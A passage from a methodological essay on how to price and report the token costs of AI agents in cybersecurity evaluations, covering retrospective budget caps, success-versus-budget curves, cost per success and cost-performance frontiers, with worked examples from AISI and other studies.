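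- Long prompts can cost extra. For prompts over 272,000 tokens, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the usual input and cache prices and 1.5 times the output price, applied to the whole request.

Total token counts are not enough to calculate a bill when long prompts carry a surcharge. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. In the 100-turn attempt, the first 50 turns would cost about 5 cents and the last 50 about 50 cents. Two attempts with the same total number of tokens could therefore have very different bills, and explaining the difference would require a record of each call.

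Some evaluators pay less than the list price or nothing, as they may have a flat-rate subscription or research credits, or work for the company that owns the model. What they paid is then a poor guide to what the same work would cost anyone else. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by pricing all their logged sessions at public rates, which gave about $40,400. Evaluators with subsidised access can do the same, and state what they actually paid separately if it matters.

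### Pricing a model that anyone can run

An evaluator can price an open-weight model in two ways. If a company offers the model as a paid service, the evaluator can multiply the token counts by that company's rates. If the evaluator runs it on rented hardware, the cost is the number of graphics processors (GPUs) multiplied by the hourly rent per GPU and the number of hours, including loading and idle time.

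*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives figures for both methods. One developer at a Taiwanese electronics company used Claude Opus through Anthropic for 28 days, then GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines for 28 more. The GLM models needed four GPUs, which Peng and colleagues priced at $4 an hour each, within a market range of $3.70 to $5.90. The table shows three ways of pricing the GLM period. The first row applies the models' published rates of $1.40 and $4.40 per million tokens to the recorded tokens, with no discount for cached input.

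| Basis for the GLM period | Total | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Published API rates | $1,283 | $1.42 |
| Four GPUs, 160 hours (one developer's share) | $2,560 | $2.83 |
| Four GPUs, reserved for all 672 hours | $10,752 | $11.87 |

The work is the same in every row, but the highest price is more than eight times the lowest. The two GPU figures differ only in how many hours are charged to the developer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is an accounting convention, since the agents ran around the clock. The hosted service is cheaper partly because it can share its hardware among many customers, while a single developer leaves much of the hardware idle. A discount for cached input would lower the API figure further.

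The price per token can also be misleading. Claude cost only $0.57 per million tokens, because 99.3% of its input came from the cache, but it processed 17 times as many tokens as the GLM models, so its total was $8,785, compared with $2,560 for a shared GPU allocation. This is why the total bill is a safer basis for comparison than the price per token. However, the two periods differed in model, scaffold and tasks, so these totals don't show which system is better value.

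An evaluator who rents GPUs must also choose how many attempts to run at once. Suppose a four-GPU machine costs $16 an hour and one attempt running alone takes an hour. That attempt costs $16, but if 16 attempts run together and take two hours because they slow one another down, they cost $2 each. A GPU-hour figure therefore can't be interpreted without the number of parallel attempts. It should also come with the type of GPU, the hourly rent, and the numerical precision of the model. Peng and colleagues, for example, fitted GLM onto four GPUs by storing most of its parameters in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected the quality of its work.

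None of these prices is the cost of the computing itself. Even a GPU's rent includes the owner's profit. The price of a commercial model may also cover research, staff and a profit, or it may be below cost to attract customers. Anthropic charges $8 per million new input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $4 for Opus 5.5, but 20 cents per million cached tokens for both. Readers can't easily infer from these prices how much computing either model needs. A dollar figure based on list prices is what an ordinary customer would pay. A government with its own data centre, or the company that built the model, would have different costs, which outsiders usually can't calculate.

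### What to record

Irregular suggests reporting token counts beside dollars, so readers can adjust for later price changes. To allow this, a report should publish the raw token counts by type, the dated price list it used, and the resulting cost in dollars. The entry for the 100-turn attempt could read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and setting | Claude Opus 5.5, high reasoning effort |
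| Calls | 100, longest prompt 200,000 tokens |
| Input tokens | 9.9 million read from cache, 0.2 million written to cache, no other input |
| Output tokens | 50,000, including reasoning |
| Prices | Anthropic's public list, 13 November 2026; standard speed, no regional surcharge, five-minute cache |
| Model bill | $3.98 |
| Auxiliary models, paid tools, machines | Listed separately, with zeros where nothing was used |

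The totals for a full evaluation should cover every attempt, including failures, with discarded runs on a separate line. Evaluators should also publish the token counts for each call where they can, because surcharges for long prompts depend on them. If a provider doesn't report a token type, evaluators should write "not reported" rather than zero, which would mean the model used none.

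## Measuring success against budget

The success-versus-budget curve *s*(*x*) plots the share of tasks or attempts that succeed against the budget allowed, *x*. An attempt's total cost and outcome give one point on this curve. If the evaluator also logs the running total after every model call, they can use the same attempts to work out how often the agent would have succeeded on any smaller budget.

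### Building the curve

The evaluator runs several attempts at each task with a high budget, ideally high enough that in most attempts the agent succeeds or gives up before reaching it. After every call, the scaffold logs cumulative tokens by type, dollars, turns and elapsed time. It also logs when the attempt first passes the test for success. That moment is easy to identify in a puzzle, because the attempt ends once the agent submits the right flag. An agent looking for crashes may build a working input early and then keep testing others. If the scaffold saves every input with its position in the log, the evaluator can grade them all afterwards and find when the first working one appeared.

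The evaluator then applies retrospective caps to the finished attempts. Under each cap, an attempt counts as solved only if it had succeeded by that point. In the notation of McFadyen and colleagues, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the final score of attempt *i* (1 for success, 0 for failure) and *κ*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Its score under a cap of *t* tokens is

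*S*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) = *s*<sub>i</sub> if *κ*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of *S*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) over all attempts. The same calculation works in dollars, turns or hours. It counts an attempt as solved even if the agent later replaces the right answer with a wrong one, so a report should state which answer counts. McFadyen and colleagues found that, when agents got no feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered solve rates on most of their benchmarks.

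Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, each with a $10 budget. Five succeed, after spending $0.40, $0.90, $1.50, $3 and $7. The other five spend the full $10 without succeeding.

| Cap | Attempts solved within the cap | Success |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1 | 10% |
| $1 | 2 | 20% |
| $2 | 3 | 30% |
| $5 | 4 | 40% |
| $10 | 5 | 50% |

These ten attempts cost $62.80. Running ten new attempts at each of the four lower caps would cost another $66.80 if they went the same way. The retrospective method also uses the same attempts at every cap, so the curve can't fall as the budget rises, as it could by chance with separate runs.

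This curve seems to level off on a linear axis, because the first dollar adds 20 points and the last five dollars add only 10. It is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of spending has the same width. The logarithmic axis is usually better, because spending on security tasks ranges from cents to hundreds of dollars and readers want to know what doubling the budget would achieve.

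### When retrospective caps are valid

A retrospective cap gives the right answer only if the agent would have acted the same way up to the cap under a real limit of the same size. That is a reasonable assumption if the agent doesn't know its budget and nothing in the scaffold depends on it.

An agent told it has $1 may go straight to the most suspicious function. If told it has $100, it may spend the first $5 compiling the project with sanitizers and setting up a fuzzer. Stopping the $100 attempt after $1 would give a score of zero, which is a poor estimate of what the agent could do if it had planned for $1. Evaluators therefore need separate runs at each budget level when agents are told their budget. The same applies if the scaffold warns the agent that its budget is running out, prompts it for a best guess near the end, or allows less reasoning per call when the budget is small. An evaluator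 who is unsure whether separate runs are needed can run fresh attempts at one low budget and compare the result with the retrospective score, which comes from cutting off larger-budget attempts at the same spending level. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the retrospective curve is unreliable.

Applying a cap to finished attempts can't show how a model would perform with a larger budget than it originally had. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) replayed finished attempts under an $0.80 cap and found no gain above that amount for one model, but that model's original limit was only $0.75. Attempts that hit a time or turn limit have the same problem, because nobody knows what they would have done with their remaining tokens.

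Evaluators can also use the log to convert one kind of limit into another, such as turns into tokens. Evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, usually limit agents to between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues found that their own attempts had used about 473,000 tokens by turn 50 and about 16 million by turn 250. Five times as many turns therefore used about 34 times as many tokens, mainly because the agent rereads a growing record at each turn. Two turn limits that evaluators describe as "generous" could allow very different numbers of tokens.

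### How much chance affects the curve

With only ten attempts, the invented curve is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the 50% success rate at $10 runs from 24% to 76%, and the interval for the 10% rate at $0.50 runs from 2% to 40%.

For a benchmark with many tasks, evaluators usually estimate the curve's uncertainty by resampling the tasks. They draw tasks at random, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculate the whole curve from that set. They repeat this about 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results at each budget forms a band around the curve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used 1,000 resamples of both tasks and runs.

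Resampling attempts as if they were independent would make the band too narrow. If an agent makes five attempts at each of 71 tasks, always solving half of the tasks and never solving the others, the 355 attempts contain no more information than 71 would. The margin of error is then about 12 points, rather than the 5 points that 355 independent attempts would give. Adding tasks therefore narrows the band more than adding attempts at the same tasks. If the benchmark is one large exercise, the evaluator can resample only the attempts, and the band doesn't show how the agent would do on a different network.

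Chance has the greatest effect at the right-hand end of the curve, where few attempts succeed but readers most want to know whether the curve has levelled off. In the invented example, the whole rise between $5 and $10 comes from one attempt that succeeded at $7. If each attempt's true probability of succeeding in that range is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of ten attempts will do so. The curve would then be flat from $5 to $10, and an evaluator could easily report a plateau that doesn't exist.

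### What larger budgets revealed

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports how models released up to November 2025 performed on some of AISI's and Irregular's private security tasks. Each organisation ran its own tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something similar to keep long attempts going. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. AISI concluded that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets, although it couldn't say precisely how much of this was due to the scaffold.

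McFadyen and colleagues followed in June with tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without. The security results came from earlier AISI runs, in which ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens, and five tried "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, with up to 100 million. Models made five attempts at each capture-the-flag task and at the network.

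To judge whether a curve had levelled off, they measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

Here *y* is the score in percentage points, *B* is the largest budget tested, and *g* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. Growth counted as weak if *g* was below 1. On the puzzles, all ten models still had a *g* above 1 at 50 million tokens.

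The threshold is easy to exceed, though. With 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are enough to give *g* = 1.9. The finding that every model was still improving therefore allows for very slow improvement in some of them. AISI's 8% suggests that improvement often wasn't slow, but 8% of the 71 tasks is only about six tasks.

On the puzzles, the study's regression estimates imply that the share of average-difficulty tasks a model could reliably solve was about 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. The newest model also needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest for the tasks it solved, or about 40% as many on the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve. Efficiency improved more on these puzzles than on any of the other benchmarks, so comparing models at one fixed budget combines gains in ability with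 gains in token efficiency.

### Does every doubling buy the same gain?

In its March study, AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. It gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 55% would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

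The relationship cannot hold near 0% and 100%, and between them its slope depends on the tasks as well as the model. AISI later explained that the rise is smooth because each larger budget brings another group of tasks within reach. If about as many tasks in a suite need 1 to 10 million tokens as need 10 to 100 million, the suite's curve will be close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If few tasks fall in the upper range, the curve will flatten, even with the same agent.

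The slope varies across the main benchmarks in the June study. The table compares scores, averaged over models, at the highest budget evaluators normally use and at the largest budget tested. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
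| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores gained little, but on a budget increase of only 37%, so they were still rising at a good rate. HealthBench scores also gained little, even though the budget rose more than 600-fold, and had been flat almost from the start. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Vulnerability-finding usually allows such checks, which is one reason to expect its success rates to keep rising for longer as budgets grow.

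A rising curve gives only a lower bound because the attempts stopped by the budget are censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more than the budget. In the invented example, the budget stopped all five failed attempts, so the success rate with unlimited money could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. If the agent had given up on three of them at $4, the rate for that agent and scaffold could be at most 70%, because only two outcomes would be unknown.

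Evaluators can calculate this range by counting how attempts ended. In the June study, agents that received feedback on their answers solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks in 68.7% of attempts and ran out of tokens in only 0.3%, so more tokens could have raised the score to 69% at most. On TerminalBench, they succeeded in 65.8% of attempts and ran out of tokens in 13.2%, so the score could have risen as high as 79%. Most of the other failed attempts ended because the evaluators stopped any agent that gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. That rule may partly explain the plateau on SWE-Bench Pro, and a scaffold that pushed the agent towards new ideas might have scored higher.

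### One long attempt or ten short ones

Retrospective caps can also show how best to divide a fixed total. To estimate what *k* attempts would achieve with a total budget *B*, the evaluator caps each recorded attempt at *B*/*k* and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contain at least one success. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded within the smaller cap, the share is

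1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*.

In the invented example, spending $10 on one attempt gives a 50% chance of success. Splitting it into two $5 attempts gives 67%, and splitting it into five $2 attempts gives 92%, because 231 of the 252 possible groups of five contain a success. For ten $1 attempts, the only possible group contains two successes, so the estimate is 100%. This is too high, because if the true chance per attempt were 20%, all ten attempts would fail 11% of the time. An evaluator needs many more than *k* recorded attempts for a reliable estimate on a single task.

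McFadyen and colleagues had at most ten attempts per task, so their estimated success rate for ten short attempts was either 0% or 100% on each task. Averaging over many tasks mostly solves this problem, but their version of FrontierMath had only 12.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten short attempts overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
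| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

The advantage of short attempts shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt, even at the largest total budget. Opus 4.6 also did worse with short attempts on TerminalBench. An evaluator who chose many short attempts because they suited older models might therefore underestimate newer ones.

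### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI also summarises progress on its puzzles as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths.

In mid-2026, AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months. This figure is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

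The gap arises because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 78 puzzles and 211 software tasks. Token use rose with human time raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that took people twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens and a one-hour task millions, but that is a steeper rise than the fitted power allows, so those examples are best treated as very rough. The plot leaves out every task that no agent solved within the budget, and those may be the ones that need the most tokens.

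The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours long, and only six tasks lasted eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it has tested, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The 60% figure is also uncertain because it compares trends fitted to such estimates.

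### Network attacks at 10 and 100 million tokens

"The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack, and it produces smoother curves than a puzzle because evaluators can count the steps an agent completes at each budget. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of the ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps.

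AISI didn't run every attempt to 100 million tokens. For Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5, it averaged 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. For two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, it stopped at 10 million. AISI marks the change on its chart, but changing the number of attempts can distort a curve. Suppose all 15 attempts average eight steps at 10 million tokens, while the five that continue average ten at that point. The line would jump by two steps even though no agent had made further progress. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing one line for the five long attempts over the whole range and a separate line for all 15 up to 10 million.

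In April, AISI said that Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. The June study tested a newer version and found that its performance levelled off within the tested range, as did Sonnet 4.5's, while the other three models were still improving. With five attempts at 32 steps each, one extra step in any attempt during the last doubling would have put a model above the threshold for still improving, so Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.5 must have gained almost nothing after 50 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been stuck at a low level. Mythos Preview was near the maximum, and an attempt that has completed all 32 steps can't gain any more.

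Luck also strongly affects counts of finished attacks. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and the earlier version in three of ten. The 95% intervals are 31–83% and 11–60%, so ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version is better at finishing this exercise. Better evidence comes from a different network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version finished in three of ten attempts and the earlier version never finished. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" as two of ten, and AISI later reported three of ten.

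### Are high budgets worth the money?

The most practical objection to measuring a full curve is the cost of large budgets. Individual attempts are affordable. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. But at $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model. At the same average, a full sweep of *Discovery or Memorization?* would cost $15,840, double its maximum cost. The paper argues that vulnerability discovery needs better efficiency as well as higher success rates, which is fair, but results at a low budget don't show how far an agent is from succeeding.

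Sampling can reduce the cost of measuring success at a larger budget if the scaffold can pause and resume attempts. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts with 10 million tokens each, of which 40 succeed and 60 run out of tokens. The evaluator continues a random 20 of those 60 to 50 million tokens. If three succeed, the best estimate is that nine of the 60 would have, for a success rate of 49% at the larger budget. This saves about two-thirds of the cost of the longer runs but widens the uncertainty interval. The choice must be random because continuing only the promising attempts would inflate the estimate.

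High budgets can also make a test too easy. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for time horizons partly because agents succeed so often without it that a horizon is impossible to calculate. The limit also keeps new results comparable with old ones. Retrospective caps remove most of the need to choose between low and high budgets, because an evaluator can run attempts at 50 million tokens and still calculate the score at 2.5 million, provided the agents don't know their budget. The evaluator can then compare the lower-budget score with earlier results and also report success rates above the limit.

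A low token limit also can't keep a test difficult for long. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Once a model solves every task, only harder tasks can show the limits of its ability. The lower part of the curve is still useful because it shows how few tokens a model needs to succeed.

### Results on real code

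Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws in *CyberGym*, the benchmark of known flaws in open-source projects, with a limit of $2 per flaw. Without the limit, and with 30 trials per flaw, it reproduced 66.7% at least once. The 30 trials cost about $45 per flaw, or $1.50 per trial.

These two results don't form a curve because Anthropic removed the limit and added 29 trials at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The scores do show that repeated trials have limited benefit, since a third of the tasks remained unsolved after 30. If every task had a 28.9% chance of success on each trial, 30 trials would solve practically all of them, so the successes must have been concentrated on the easier tasks.

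Sonnet 4.5 also searched the projects for flaws that nobody had reported. It found one in 5% of cases with a single trial and in more than 33% of projects with 30 trials. If every trial had an independent 5% chance of success on every project, 30 trials would have found one in 79% of projects. The rate still rose more than sixfold, compared with 2.3-fold for known flaws. A single trial may therefore make a search for unknown bugs look much less productive than it would be with 30.

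Newer models score much higher on the known flaws. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1%, GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.8%. All three score higher than Sonnet 4.5 did in 30 trials, and Mythos Preview did so with a single attempt per task. This is strong evidence of progress, but comparing these scores with the 28.9% requires knowing what each model cost per task, because even the cost of a single attempt could differ greatly when there is no dollar limit.

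Some tasks on real code gain little from longer attempts. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents had to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. A one-hour cap applied afterwards would have kept all 56 successes of the XHigh configuration and 45 of the 47 for Medium. The study ran each configuration only once on its set of flaws, so the exact counts would probably change in a repeat run.

Extra budget mattered more in the follow-up experiment in *Discovery or Memorization?*, which gave agents more time and money on ten flaws in business software. Five of the eight successful attempts finished within the benchmark's usual time and cost limits, and three needed more of both. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for seven of the eight successes, but together the eight covered only three of the ten flaws.

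One of the failures was the attempt described earlier that ran out of time after spending $13.18. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 10,000 possible ID numbers and tested for many common weaknesses but never worked out which user, record and system state the flaw involved. Evaluators would have to count the attempt as censored, but more of the same search would probably not have helped. Evaluators can't tell from a spending log whether an attempt was like this one or was close to succeeding, so they should also read some of the failed transcripts before deciding whether to pay for a higher budget.

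## Cost per success and cost-performance frontiers

Irregular proposes combining the success rate and the average cost per attempt into cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. A buyer can't work out the cost of one solved task from either figure alone.

### Deriving the figure

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds and *c* the average cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Someone who keeps starting new attempts until one succeeds will need 1/*p* of them on average, so the expected bill is

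cost per success = *c* / *p*.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio from the economics of production, which concerns the lowest cost at which a producer can make one unit of output. Here the unit is a correct solution. If a model never succeeds, *p* is zero and the cost is infinite.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is nearly true when fresh copies of an agent work on an unchanged task, but not when agents leave notes for later attempts or when the target changes after a failure.

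Splitting the average cost shows where the money goes. If a successful attempt costs *c*<sub>s</sub> on average and a failed one *c*<sub>f</sub>, then

cost per success = *c*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>f</sub> (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The second term is the cost of the failed attempts before each success. At a 2% success rate, an average of 49 failures come before each success, so the cost of a failed attempt affects the total far more than the cost of a successful one.

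A budget equal to the expected cost may also produce no successes. When *p* is small, 1/*p* attempts give only about a 63% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three times as much money.

### The effect of the cap

The ten invented attempts used earlier to build a success-versus-budget curve give a different cost per success at each cap.

| Cap | Total spent | Successes | Cost per success | Cost of the latest extra success |
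|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $4.90 | 1 | $4.90 | $4.90 |
| $1 | $9.30 | 2 | $4.65 | $4.40 |
| $2 | $16.80 | 3 | $5.60 | $7.50 |
| $5 | $35.80 | 4 | $8.95 | $19.00 |
| $10 | $62.80 | 5 | $12.56 | $27.00 |

Cost per success falls when the cap rises from $0.50 to $1, then climbs. It falls as long as the next success costs less than the average so far. Raising the cap to $1 adds a second success for $4.40, which is below the $4.90 average. The third success costs $7.50 and raises the average, because seven unsuccessful attempts each cost another dollar.

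AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on some of their difficult private security challenges. Few attempts get far enough to succeed on a very small budget, while on a very large one, most of the extra money goes to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve. AISI therefore suggests calculating cost per success at several budgets, so that a single high budget doesn't make a task look more expensive than it is.

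The lowest point can understate the cost per success, though. A cap of exactly $0.40 would give the invented agent a cost per success of $4.00, lower than any figure in the table, but only because that cap fits the one attempt that happened to succeed at $0.40. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the cap on one set of attempts and calculating the cost per success on another.

AISI also suggests that finding the dip can maximise the estimate of a model's capability without overspending. This is doubtful for a suite of tasks, because the cap with the lowest cost per success will usually suit the easier ones. Any task that needs more money than the cap allows will go unsolved however often the agent tries. The dip is useful for estimating the cost of a success, but an evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do should test higher caps.

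### How uncertain the figure is

Irregular gives two examples from its own challenges, both with an unnamed state-of-the-art model. In the first, the model had to exploit a program's incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In the second, the simulated network attack described earlier, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Some of the difference comes from the cut-offs, which were 100 iterations in the first challenge and 1,000 in the second.

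Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved even if the chance of success is slim, as long as the cost is manageable. The principle is sound for an attacker who can keep trying, but these two figures may be too uncertain to support it. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, though a rate of 4.16% fits one success in 24. If that was the count, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is 0.105% to 21.1%. At $40.18 a run, that interval corresponds to a cost per success of about $190 to $38,000. A hobbyist could afford $190, but $38,000 would be too much for many of the small-scale attackers Irregular has in mind.

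More runs would narrow the range. Ten successes in 240 runs would give the same success rate, with an interval of about $530 to $2,000 per success, but the test would cost over $9,600.

The successful run in the network challenge cost $7.15. If it was the only success, stopping every run at that amount would have produced the same result for at most $172, and more than four-fifths of the $965 was spent continuing failed runs towards the iteration limit. The $172 estimate has the same hindsight bias as the $0.40 cap, but it shows how strongly an evaluator's choice of cut-off can affect a figure that looks like a property of the model.

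Even when an agent never succeeds, its results can put a lower bound on its cost per success. Suppose an agent fails 100 times at $10 an attempt. With 95% confidence, its success rate is below 2.95%, because an agent with a higher rate would fail 100 times in a row less than 5% of the time. Its cost per success is therefore above about $340. The results give no upper bound, since the agent may be unable to do the task at all.

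After a long run of failures, this lower limit on the cost per success is always about a third of the money spent. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, and distinguishes a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens from one abandoned after $2. If the $10,000 were spent on many equal attempts, the failures would support a claim that a success costs more than about $3,300.

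Irregular also treats zero successes as a likely capability threshold, and any success as a question of price. It is hard to distinguish the two with 100 attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, so zero successes and one success are similar evidence, even though the calculated cost per success is infinite for zero and $1,000 for one.

### Tasks that no budget solves

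Evaluators often divide the cost of running a whole benchmark by the number of tasks solved. This average combines tasks the agent always solves with tasks it never will, and spending the average amount on a task of the second kind would not produce a solution.

In an invented example, two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A spends $1 on each task, always solves eight and never solves the other two. Agent B spends 10 cents on each, always solves five and never solves the rest. The pooled cost per success is $1.25 for A and 20 cents for B, so B looks like much better value.

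Erol and colleagues calculate the cost of each task separately and then average. To keep the average finite, they give a human expert any task that the expert can solve more cheaply than the model. If an expert charges $200 a task, the average cost per task across all ten tasks is $40.80 with A and $100.05 with B, which reverses the ranking. The method assumes that the buyer knows in advance which tasks to give the expert, and that the expert nearly always succeeds. Neither assumption is safe for vulnerability finding, but the method does assign unsolved tasks a high cost instead of leaving them almost entirely out of the result.

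It also showed that the cheapest model depends on task difficulty. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about a twentieth as much per correct answer as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the average cost, with the expert as a fallback, was $2.03 for o3-mini and $15.33 for Llama. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the tasks involved security.

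An average can also hide differences in reliability. One agent may solve the same half of the tasks on every attempt, while another has a 50% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. At equal cost per attempt, they have the same success rate and the same cost per success. With four attempts at each task, the first agent still solves 50% of the tasks, while the second solves 94%. Readers can tell the two apart only if the evaluator publishes results for each task, or at least the number of tasks each agent never solved.

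### Building a frontier

A cost-performance frontier consists of the tested configurations that no other tested configuration dominates. A configuration is a model with a particular scaffold, cap and reasoning effort. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and success and better on at least one of them. The frontier lets readers decide whether a higher success rate is worth a higher price, which a single ratio can't show.

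Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, has an early frontier of this kind for the *Cybench* puzzles. GPT-4o and o1-mini each solved 12.5% of them, but GPT-4o cost $7.97 and o1-mini cost $10.44, so GPT-4o dominates o1-mini. GPT-4o mini solved 7.5% for $0.48, so it dominates Llama 3.1 405B, which solved none for $2.93. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini dominates the other, because GPT-4o solved more and GPT-4o mini cost less. All four models are long out of date.

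To build a frontier, an evaluator sorts the configurations from cheapest to most expensive and keeps each one only if its success rate is higher than that of every configuration before it. The cost should be the average over all attempts, including failures.

Kassianik and colleagues published enough data in July 2026 to do this for more recent models. They gave each model three attempts at each of 39 *Cybench* puzzles, with the same scaffold and usually a $2.10 cap per attempt. For GPT-5.5, they report a 94.1% success rate at $1.16 per solve. They calculated that price by dividing the cost of all three rounds by the average number of puzzles solved per round, so it is about three times the cost per success as defined here. The reported costs must cover all three rounds, because Claude Opus 4.8's $94.58 total would average $2.43 per attempt over 39 attempts, and no attempt could cost much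 more than $2.10. Dividing GPT-5.5's total cost by all 110 of its successes gives 39 cents per success. The models rank in the same order either way.

The table shows all nine configurations from the study's main *Cybench* comparison, with costs recalculated per attempt and per success.

| Model and cap | Success | Refusals | Run cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
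| GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $1.55 | $0.01 | $0.14 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, $2.10 | 0% | 117 | $1.64 | $0.01 | No successes | No |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $30.43 | $0.26 | $0.34 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 | $36.63 | $0.31 | $0.48 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 | $40.66 | $0.35 | $0.44 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $42.47 | $0.36 | $0.39 | Yes |
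| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $48.88 | $0.42 | $0.48 | No |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, $0.75 | 43.9% | 0 | $64.58 | $0.57 | $1.29 | No |
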